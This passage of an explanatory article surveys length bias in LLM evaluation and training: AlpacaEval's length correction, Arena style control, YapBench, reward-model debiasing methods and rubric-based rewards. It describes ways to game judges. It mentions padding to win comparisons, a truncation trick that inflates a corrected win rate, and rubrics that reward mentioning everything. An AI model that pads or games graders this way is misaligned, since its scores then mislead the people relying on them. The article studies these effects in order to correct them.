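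| I, the instruction | (ψm − ψb) × γ | An adjustment for how hard the request is for the baseline |

In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences across requests, and φ is the size of the bonus. Because tanh levels off at 1, each further increase in length adds less: a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and two as 0.96. In the instruction term, γ is the difficulty of the request, and the two ψ values describe how strongly each model's results depend on it.

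Suppose a model has a raw win rate of 60% and one typical request represents all 805. The model's answer to that request is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with φ = 0.8, M = −0.20 and I = 0.

| | M | L | I | Sum | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As judged | −0.20 | 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 | 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| With the length term set to zero | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 45% |

The model seemed to beat the baseline, but the regression predicts that it would lose at equal length. The actual calculation sets L to zero for every request and averages the 805 resulting probabilities.

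Dubois and colleagues estimate φ separately for each model, mainly from whether the model does better on requests where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's. This works only if the difference in length varies between requests. If a model always wrote twice as much as the baseline, L would hardly change, and the regression couldn't distinguish it from M.

To see whether models could game the benchmark, the researchers told them either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

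| Model | Score | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the gain GPT-4 Turbo got from being asked for more detail, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points. Either some of the extra detail was useful or the correction was incomplete.

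Correcting for length also changed the ranking. One version of GPT-4 wrote answers just over half as long as the baseline's and had a raw win rate of 15.8%. An open model trained on preferences wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and had a raw win rate of 34.9%. After the correction, their win rates were almost the same, at 30.2% and 30.0%.

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on requests where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate on requests where it wrote less. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

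| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Points gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so the first column suggests that the correction brought AlpacaEval closer to human preferences. The comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement over the raw win rate had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be luck.

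The cheat in the last column is to cut most answers down to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. Because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, the regression wrongly predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were full length. A version of GPT-4 that cheated this way had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% by adding a penalty for large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

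### Style control on the Arena

Human votes need a similar correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran Chatbot Arena added four features to its Bradley-Terry regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

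A 20-token gap thus counts as only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one estimates a single length effect for all models.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these are effects per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers also contain more lists. With all four features included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

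The site is now a company called Arena, and style control is still part of its method. Arena's *FAQ* mentions it as an extension of the rating system, and LMArena has published the code in *Arena-Rank*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the correction. The corrected version seems to be the usual default, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the search leaderboard as an exception. That leaderboard switched to the ordinary rating by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

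Arena now also uses the regression to correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added a term for each bias. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

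These choices can decide which model ranks first. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. If the length effect is still as large as in 2024, a model could gain seven points on an uncorrected leaderboard by making its answers a sixth of a standard deviation longer.

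### Word limits and shortest sufficient answers

Evaluators can also keep length from affecting scores, most simply by giving both models the same limit, such as 100 words. Padding then leaves less room for useful content. The study of writers imitating famous authors capped each passage at 450 words.

If the limit is 100 words, the evaluator has to decide what to do with an answer of 130. Counting it as a loss means the test partly measures whether the model follows the limit, and cutting it off at 100 words may remove the main point. A fixed limit also suits the home cook better than the caterer.

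An evaluator can instead let the model write at any length and compare its answer with one of similar length. Hu and colleagues did this in AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval (cited in Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026). This prevents a judge from rewarding extra length, but two equally padded answers can still tie.

Borisov and colleagues' own benchmark, YapBench, measures padding more directly. It has 304 prompts that need only a very short answer:

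- 60 contain nothing to answer, such as "42" or "fix this", so the best reply is a brief question or acknowledgement.
- 126 ask for a single fact.
- 118 ask for one line of code or a single command.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on the prompt is the number of extra characters it wrote:

YapScore = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

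The shortest sufficient answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its YapScore is 12, the number of extra characters. The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three categories. A companion measure, YapTax, is the cost of the extra tokens per 1,000 prompts.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and model settings. The newest date from December 2025, though a live leaderboard adds later ones.

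| Model | Nothing to answer | Single fact | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the best score of all 76. Borisov and colleagues rightly conclude that newer and more capable models aren't necessarily more concise, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's top rank depends heavily on the prompts with nothing to answer, such as "42". GPT-5 came 14th overall, but would have come first on the other two categories alone, where it averaged 15 extra characters and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 25. Each category has a third of the weight, though people probably ask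 for facts and commands far more often than they type "42".

The researchers also report that models have become slightly wordier over time. The correlation between release date and YapIndex was only 0.21 across 57 models, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. This hardly matters for comparing ordinary chatbots, because the questions are easy, but a model that answered "No" to everything would get a nearly perfect score. The benchmark also can't show whether a model pads a two-page explanation, because nobody could agree on the shortest sufficient version. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that need detail, so that the test doesn't reward models for being too brief.

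*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) tested models on questions whose answers have at most three tokens and counted anything longer as verbose. It found that 74% of Mistral 7B's answers were verbose, compared with 14% of Llama 3 70B's.

People can judge the verbosity of longer answers against what the request needs, as in the annotation guide for *HelpSteer2* (2024). The same number of words can then count as succinct for one request and verbose for another. But under the guide, a very long list is usually verbose even if each item is concise, which penalises length as well as padding.

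Borisov and colleagues' ConCISE measure doesn't need an ideal answer for comparison. Language models shorten the text in three ways, and a judge checks whether the meaning is preserved. This comes close to measuring verbosity, but it misses unnecessary content because the shortened text must keep everything the answer says. If an answer to a cook included a tightly written paragraph on the history of rice, that paragraph would remain even though the cook doesn't need it.

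### Facts and useful points per 100 words

A density measure divides the content of an answer by its length. The result depends on what counts as content.

| Unit | How to count it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | A program counts the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, each of which roughly expresses one idea | Repetition and stacked adjectives raise the count |
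| Fact | A language model splits the answer into single claims, and a checker removes the false ones | The count depends on how finely the model splits, and irrelevant facts count in full |
| Useful point | A reader lists what the person needs to know, then counts each point the answer covers once | Someone has to write the list, and readers may disagree about it |

One person might find 11 facts in the 60-word rice answer, treating "flat" and "in sealed bags" as separate instructions, while another might group them into six pieces of advice. The density is 18 facts per 100 words by the first count and 10 by the second.

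Automatic fact counts also depend on how the model splits sentences. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), language models generally found two or three more facts in a text than human annotators did, because they split compound sentences into smaller parts. That is tolerable if the same model counts the facts in every answer, but fact densities from different studies aren't comparable.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* itself measures verbosity by subtraction:

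ΔK = facts in the model's answer − facts in the reference answer

The result is positive when the model gave more facts than the reference and negative when it gave fewer. Extra and missing facts can cancel out, so an answer that omits five necessary facts and adds five irrelevant ones scores zero, the same as a perfect answer. The measure also doesn't count padding that contains no facts, such as praise for the question. Dividing by the number of words would detect that padding.

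A measure that counts the claims in an answer needs to exclude false ones, or it will reward models for making things up. *HALoGEN* (2025), a test of how often models invent things, found that 1,806 of the 2,937 claims in Alpaca 7B's summaries were invented.

A cheaper method replaces facts with matching words. The "information density" in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) is

density = length penalty × ROUGE precision

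ROUGE precision is the share of the answer's words or phrases that also appear in a reference answer. The penalty lowers the score of answers longer than the reference. If 54 words of the 300-word rice answer matched the reference, its precision would be 0.18 before the penalty. Like BLEU, the measure is also biased against answers worded differently from the reference.

Every density measure also has the flaw that leaving things out can raise the score. "Yes, for up to a month" gives two facts in six words, or 33 per 100 words, compared with 18 for the full answer, but it omits the warning about the toxin. Density is therefore useful only alongside a check that the answer covers what the reader needs. Text so compressed that it is hard to read can also score well.

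An evaluator who has a list of useful points can report both coverage and the number of useful points per 100 words. If the cook needs six points and both rice answers contain all of them, their coverage is equal, but the short answer has 10 useful points per 100 words and the long one has two.

### When length is part of quality

The main objection to statistical correction is that a better answer is sometimes longer because it is better. Removing the effect of length may then remove real merit. Three paths lead from an answer's content to the judge's verdict:

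```
useful detail → better answer → verdict
useful detail → longer answer → verdict
padding       → longer answer → verdict
```

A good judge rewards length only when it adds useful detail. Any other effect of length on the score is length bias. An evaluator who could measure useful detail could separate its effect from that bias. AlpacaEval's regression includes length but no measure of useful detail, so it may attribute to length an effect that comes from the detail.

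Correcting for length can remove an advantage the model earned, even when the judge is perfect. Suppose half of the requests need a lot of detail. On these, the tested model writes more than the baseline and wins 70% of the time because its detail is useful. On the rest, both models write equally long answers and each wins half the time. The raw win rate is 60%. In the regression, longer answers are associated with more wins, so unless the instruction term explains the difference, the predicted win rate at equal length is 50%, and the model's whole advantage disappears.

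LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that working through the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It called its analysis observational and planned to run randomised trials.

The best reply is that the correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the Arena's. Arena voters were free to reward useful detail, and LMSYS had not yet introduced style control at the time of the comparison. If the correction had mostly removed merit that people care about, agreement between the rankings should have fallen. It rose or at least held steady, which suggests that the judge overrated length more than people did. But this evidence covers only the ranking of whole models on fairly simple requests. It doesn't show that the correction is fair to a particular model, or on tasks where detail is essential.

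The prompting test also supports the correction. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its raw win rate by 14 points, although the model itself was unchanged. Some of the detail may have been useful, but a benchmark is a poor guide to which model is better if one sentence in the prompt can change the score that much. Asking for concise answers still lowered the win rate by eight points after the correction, which is harder to interpret. Perhaps the shorter answers left out something useful and the judge rightly penalized them.

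Length is also an unreliable sign of quality. Borisov and colleagues cite work in which verbose answers to short questions were often less accurate and tended to appear when the model was uncertain. This doesn't prove that padding makes answers worse, because hard questions may cause both the errors and the extra words.

Arena publishes scores with and without the correction, which at least shows how much a model's rank depends on it. Researchers could test whether the correction is right by having editors cut whatever readers wouldn't miss from the longer answers, then asking new readers to compare the trimmed answers with the baseline's. If a model still won 60% of the comparisons, its advantage would have come from the content, and a corrected score of 45% would be too low.

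## Training and prompting models to write less padding

Correcting a benchmark for length changes a model's score but not its answers. Developers can reduce padding in the answers themselves by fixing the reward model before training with it, telling the finished model to be brief, or blocking certain phrases while it writes.

All of these methods can shorten an answer by cutting either padding or something the reader needs. Hardly any of the experiments counted padding directly, so the best substitute is the raw win rate. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so if a model writes much less and still wins more comparisons, the cuts were probably mostly padding. A length-controlled win rate is weaker evidence because the correction already gives a model credit for writing short answers.

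### A fixed penalty for length

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

new score = old score − α × length

A length penalty subtracts α points from an answer's reward score for each character, so if α is 0.001, an answer loses one point per 1,000 characters. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied this penalty to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labeled as better. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

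α is hard to choose because reward models score on different scales. The same penalty that helped most models had no effect on Eurus-RM-7B's preference for wordy answers. It was too strong for InternLM2-7B, whose ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.89 with the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking before the penalty and 0.72 after it.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues' own method, post-hoc calibration, estimates the bias from the reward model's scores:

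1. The reward model scores a large batch of answers.
2. For each answer, a program averages the scores of all answers of similar length.
3. The program subtracts that average from the answer's score.

The result is how much better an answer scored than others of its length. A refined version fits a line through the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight. Neither version requires retraining, and calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one ordinary processor. Across 33 models, the refined version raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, and no model lost more than about one point. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it to 0.21.

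The two methods can disagree about the same pair of answers. Suppose a reward model scores the short rice answer (about 300 characters) at 1.0 and the long one (about 1,500) at 2.6. Its average score is 0.5 for answers of around 300 characters and 2.5 for answers of around 1,500.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.0 | 2.6 | Long |
| Fixed penalty | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1 | Long |
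| Calibration | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.6 − 2.5 = 0.1 | Short |

The long answer leads by 1.6 points. The penalty subtracts 1.2, which leaves the long answer ahead. Calibration subtracts 2.0, the difference between this reward model's average scores for the two lengths, which puts the short answer first. The methods disagree whenever the lead falls between the two amounts. With a less biased reward model, they can disagree in the opposite direction. If the averages were 0.5 and 0.9 and the long answer led by 0.8, calibration would subtract only 0.4 and leave it ahead, while the penalty would put the short answer first.

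Neither method uses the text of the answers, so two answers of equal length keep their original order even if one is padded and the other is full of useful detail. Both methods therefore rely on the reward model to detect padding once length no longer counts. Calibration also assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average, so, like AlpacaEval's correction, it can remove points that longer answers deserved. Huang and colleagues add a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias, but the scores alone can't show which part to subtract.

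They also used the corrected scores to choose better and worse answers for DPO training. The table shows two of their four combinations of language model and reward model.

| Scores used for training | Llama 3 8B, characters | Length-controlled win rate | Gemma 2 9B, characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,404 | 41.8% | 2,106 | 63.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 1,989 | 50.0% | 1,426 | 66.3% |
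| Calibration | 1,867 | 51.4% | 1,780 | 70.5% |

For Llama, the penalty achieved 85% of the gain from calibration. For Gemma, it produced the shortest answers but only 42% of the gain, so it probably cut useful content as well as padding.

### Separate scores for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train the reward model to produce two scores for each answer, one for quality and one for length. Training pursues three goals at once:

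- The sum of the two scores should predict which answer people chose, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length) should be as low as possible. At its minimum of −1, the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows it perfectly.
- |W_Q · W_L| should be close to zero. W_Q and W_L are the weights that turn the model's internal representation of an answer into the two scores, so this pushes the scores to draw on different features of the text.

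If raters chose an answer only because it was long, the length score can account for their choice, so the quality score doesn't have to. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But ODIN still scored longer answers higher more often than people preferred them. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and on pairs where they preferred the shorter one, implies that the standard reward model scored the longer answer higher about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. The correlation is calculated across answers to many different requests, so it can be near zero even when the model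 tends to score the longer of two answers to the same request higher.

The best evidence that ODIN improves content comes from a small human study. Eight students compared answers from policies with about the same average answer length, so neither side could gain much from length. In all three comparisons, they preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty, although each comparison used only 60 requests.

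Chen and colleagues also tried to limit length by adjusting the training algorithm. A stronger penalty for straying from the starting model kept answers shorter but lowered the win score, because the model had learned less. Capping the reward helped at some settings, but they found no simple rule for choosing the cap.

### Pairs that separate length from content

A reward model might learn to ignore length more reliably if length and content varied separately in its training data. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, create such data by rewriting existing answers. They call the rewrites counterfactual because each one shows what an answer would have looked like if only its length or only its content had been different.

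They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions that kept the content but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler, and versions that kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details. Another model discarded rewrites that didn't keep or change the meaning as intended.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If it switches to B once A has been shortened to the same length, its first choice probably depended on length. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as biased if more than half of such comparisons changed the verdict, which happened for 47% of the pairs. They then trained reward models on two kinds of new example:

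- B beats the shortened version of A.
- A beats a version of A that is just as long but has worse content.

A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the original reward model. Its raw win rate against Llama 2 7B was still higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2% compared with 19.0%. Kim and colleagues' own version of ODIN halved the length, but its raw win rate was only 11.3%, so it seems to have removed a lot of useful content.

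The new reward model's success is hard to explain, because its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Chatbot Arena comparisons where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49% after retraining, and the retrained model scored 51% on RewardBench. Retraining removed a strong bias, but these scores are little evidence that the model could recognise quality. All the models had only three billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

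The examples also have two weaknesses. No person confirmed that B was better than the shortened A, since that label came from a change in the reward model's ranking. The two answers in each training example are also about equally long, so no example shows a concise answer beating a padded version of itself. The method trains a reward model to ignore padding, but developers could train it to penalize padding by adding pairs in which the shorter of two answers with the same content wins.

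### Fitting the shape of the bias

A fixed penalty assumes that every extra token earns the same undeserved bonus. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small neural network learn the shape of the bias instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. A standard reward model trains on human preferences and picks up a length bias.
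2. The small network receives only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward.
3. The reward model continues training with an added penalty, |correlation(reward, network's prediction)|, while still learning to predict people's choices. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so that the network can keep up as the bias changes.

The reward rose almost linearly with length for answers of up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve became much flatter and sometimes fell slightly. The 2025 preprint by Zhao, Cai and colleagues described a linear rise, then a slower rise for medium-length answers, then erratic variation for long ones. The final version omits the erratic phase. Both versions used a dataset of mostly short answers, so the curve is least certain for long ones.

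The shape matters because a fixed penalty per token keeps adding up after the bonus has stopped growing. Suppose the bonus grows by one point over the first 100 tokens and then stays level. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bonus at 100 tokens but subtracts three points from a 300-token answer, whose bonus is only one point. Huang and colleagues' calibration also avoids this problem because it estimates the bias separately around each length, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

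The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with people, and win rate is the raw win rate against the model before DPO training.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter one | Tokens per answer after DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 61.7% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 62.9% |
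| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 63.2% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 67.3% |

FiMi-RM shortened responses by 31% and raised the win rate by almost six points, so most of the text it removed was probably padding. With Gemma 2 9B, responses were 29% shorter and the win rate rose by two points. For Qwen, overall accuracy at predicting people's choices hardly changed. The comparison may understate how well the fixed penalty works, because it might have done better with a larger α.

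### When a request needs detail

These repairs treat length the same way for every request, so they can take away credit for detail that a caterer needs but a home cook doesn't. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers, and they leave open whether the ideal correlation between length and reward is exactly zero.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, respond with a method called ALBM. Like ODIN, it learns separate scores for quality and length, but it keeps both. A third part of the reward model reads the request and decides how much length should count:

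score = quality score + w(request) × length score

Suppose the long rice answer scores 0.3 points lower than the short one on quality and 1 point higher on length. The short answer then scores 0.2 points higher overall if w is 0.1 for the home cook, and the long one scores 0.3 points higher if w is 0.6 for the caterer.

On WebGPT, ALBM matched people's choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a standard reward model and 57.9% for ODIN. Bu and colleagues also report that ODIN failed on 45% of "length-sensitive" pairs and ALBM on 30%. However, they sorted the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer answer, not by what the request needed. Any reward model that rewards length less will tend to fail more often on pairs where people chose the longer answer, so these failure rates don't show that ALBM can identify which requests need detail.

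A better test compared four types of question, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. ALBM relied more on length for the types where people's ratings were more closely related to length. This is how the method is supposed to work, though four types is a small sample.

After training, the ALBM policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, the standard policy's 261 and ODIN's 206. In comparisons between ALBM and the standard policy, GPT-4o preferred ALBM's answer 37% of the time and the standard policy's 28%. ODIN lost to the standard policy, 28% to 31%. The judge may have favoured longer answers, which would help ALBM against ODIN but not against the standard policy.

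ALBM adjusts how much length counts but doesn't measure what the extra words contain. If the caterer's request gets a high w, a padded answer gets the same length bonus as a detailed one of the same length. Removing that padding would require a quality score that detects it, or a list of what this caterer needs to know.

### Instructions and verbosity settings

Users and companies that build on a finished model usually can't retrain its reward model, but they can ask for shorter answers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the model's answers are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. It recommends a short instruction to be concise, with a reminder near the end if the prompt is long. Lowering the "effort" setting reduces how much the model thinks but doesn't reliably shorten what the user reads.

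For reports and other files, the guide separately suggests telling the model to avoid "filler sections, redundant summaries, or boilerplate". It recommends describing when to write progress updates during a long task and what they should contain. Examples of the desired style tend to work better than lists of things to avoid. Anthropic gives no measurements for any of this advice. The advice may soon be out of date, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to a separate guide for each model and lists response length among the things that changed in both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

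OpenAI offers a verbosity setting with three levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* shows what it did to two requests to GPT-5 mini.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 tokens | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 tokens | 943 | 2,381 |

These are single runs, and the counts probably include hidden reasoning, since the program at the low setting is only 14 lines long. The setting changes what the model delivers as well as how many words it uses. At the high setting, the program gained command-line options, a second sorting method, checks and usage examples. These may be useful in a program that many people run, but they are padding for someone who only wanted to sort some numbers. Even the low-setting program included unrequested code to time the sort.

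The verbosity setting defaults to medium, but OpenAI suggests starting with low for concise answers in its guide to GPT-5.5. The setting influences detail but doesn't impose a hard limit, according to OpenAI's help pages. Developers who need one can cap the number of tokens, which cuts off anything longer.

Telling a model to be brief doesn't tell it what to cut, so it may cut the wrong things. GPT-4 Turbo perhaps did so when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise.

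Numerical limits can also harm the work. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command) and at most 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problem. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 then both scored 3% lower with the limits on one test in a broader set. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

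Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits caused the drop, but it says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. A sentence written between two steps may help the model keep track of its work even if it's useless to the person watching. Developers could avoid this conflict by hiding the working notes and limiting only the text meant for the user.

### Suppressing overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) target phrases that a model repeats across many answers. They found these phrases by having models write 2,000 stories each and comparing the frequency of words and phrases with human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.

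Their sampler, a program that controls how a model picks each token, checks the text as it appears. When it finds a banned phrase, it goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and lets the model choose again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which allows a listed phrase freely, to 1, which effectively bans it. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The formula cuts the word's probability from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, about 5% of that. The sampler discards candidates with less than 10% of the leading candidate's probability, so it rejects "mural" and uses "tapestry". With s at 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them when the request required them.

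At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase, and it can also block sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". But going back so often slowed text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users would need such long lists.

Training can make the change permanent without slowing the model down. Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains the model only at the point where a banned phrase would begin. It makes several alternative tokens more likely than the unwanted one, stops once the gap is large enough, and penalises changes to the scores of other tokens. The table compares it with DPO on the same examples for Gemma 3 12B. Variety measures vocabulary diversity in the output, with the original model at 100.

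| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long-story score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO did less damage than DPO but still had side effects. With 2,000 banned phrases, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. On Llama 3.3 70B, which this kind of training damaged more easily, a gentler version removed only 66% of the banned phrases. Both writing scores came from language models, and Paech and colleagues leave checking them with human readers to future work.

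Blocking a phrase removes padding only if the phrase was padding and the model doesn't replace it with more padding. Replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" makes a story less recognisable as AI writing but no shorter. The sampler could leave the 300-word rice answer unchanged, because the answer's repeated instructions and closing summary might not contain any phrase on the list.

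## Grading and training with rubrics

A rubric lets a developer change the grader's taste directly, for example by taking points off for repetition, whereas banning phrases leaves that taste unchanged. Researchers now often use rubric scores as the reward for tasks that have no automatic test. But most rubrics list things an answer should contain, and training on them can make padding worse.

### From criteria to a reward

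Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward in four steps:

1. A language model reads a request and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that request.
2. It labels each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).
3. The policy answers the request, and a model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion.
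4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight.

The reward is therefore a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the recommended dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that met every criterion except the dose would still get a reward of 4.3 / 5.3, or about 0.81.

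In a variant of the method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than adding up separate verdicts. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that a judge grades against doctors' criteria. It improved results by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

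| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using a reference answer alone, and adding a rubric raised the score by about four more points. Some of those four points may come from how the test is graded, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but less likely to come from the grading, since each question has a correct answer.

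The score was 37.2% with or without criteria about pitfalls, perhaps because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. This is a problem for anyone who wants a rubric to discourage pitfalls such as padding.

### How a checklist pays for breadth

Suppose a developer trains a model on the rice question with this checklist, which has no criterion for length or repetition.

| Criterion | Weight | 60-word answer | Long answer without the cooling advice | Long answer with everything |
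|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the rice within an hour | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Give a storage time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reheat once, until steaming hot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use sealed bags | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give the freezer temperature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label the bags with the date | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Say which kinds of rice freeze best | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggest dishes for leftover rice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
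| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The second answer leaves out the most important safety advice but still scores higher than the first, because four easy extras are worth more than one important point. Under this scoring, the surest way to get a high reward is to mention everything.

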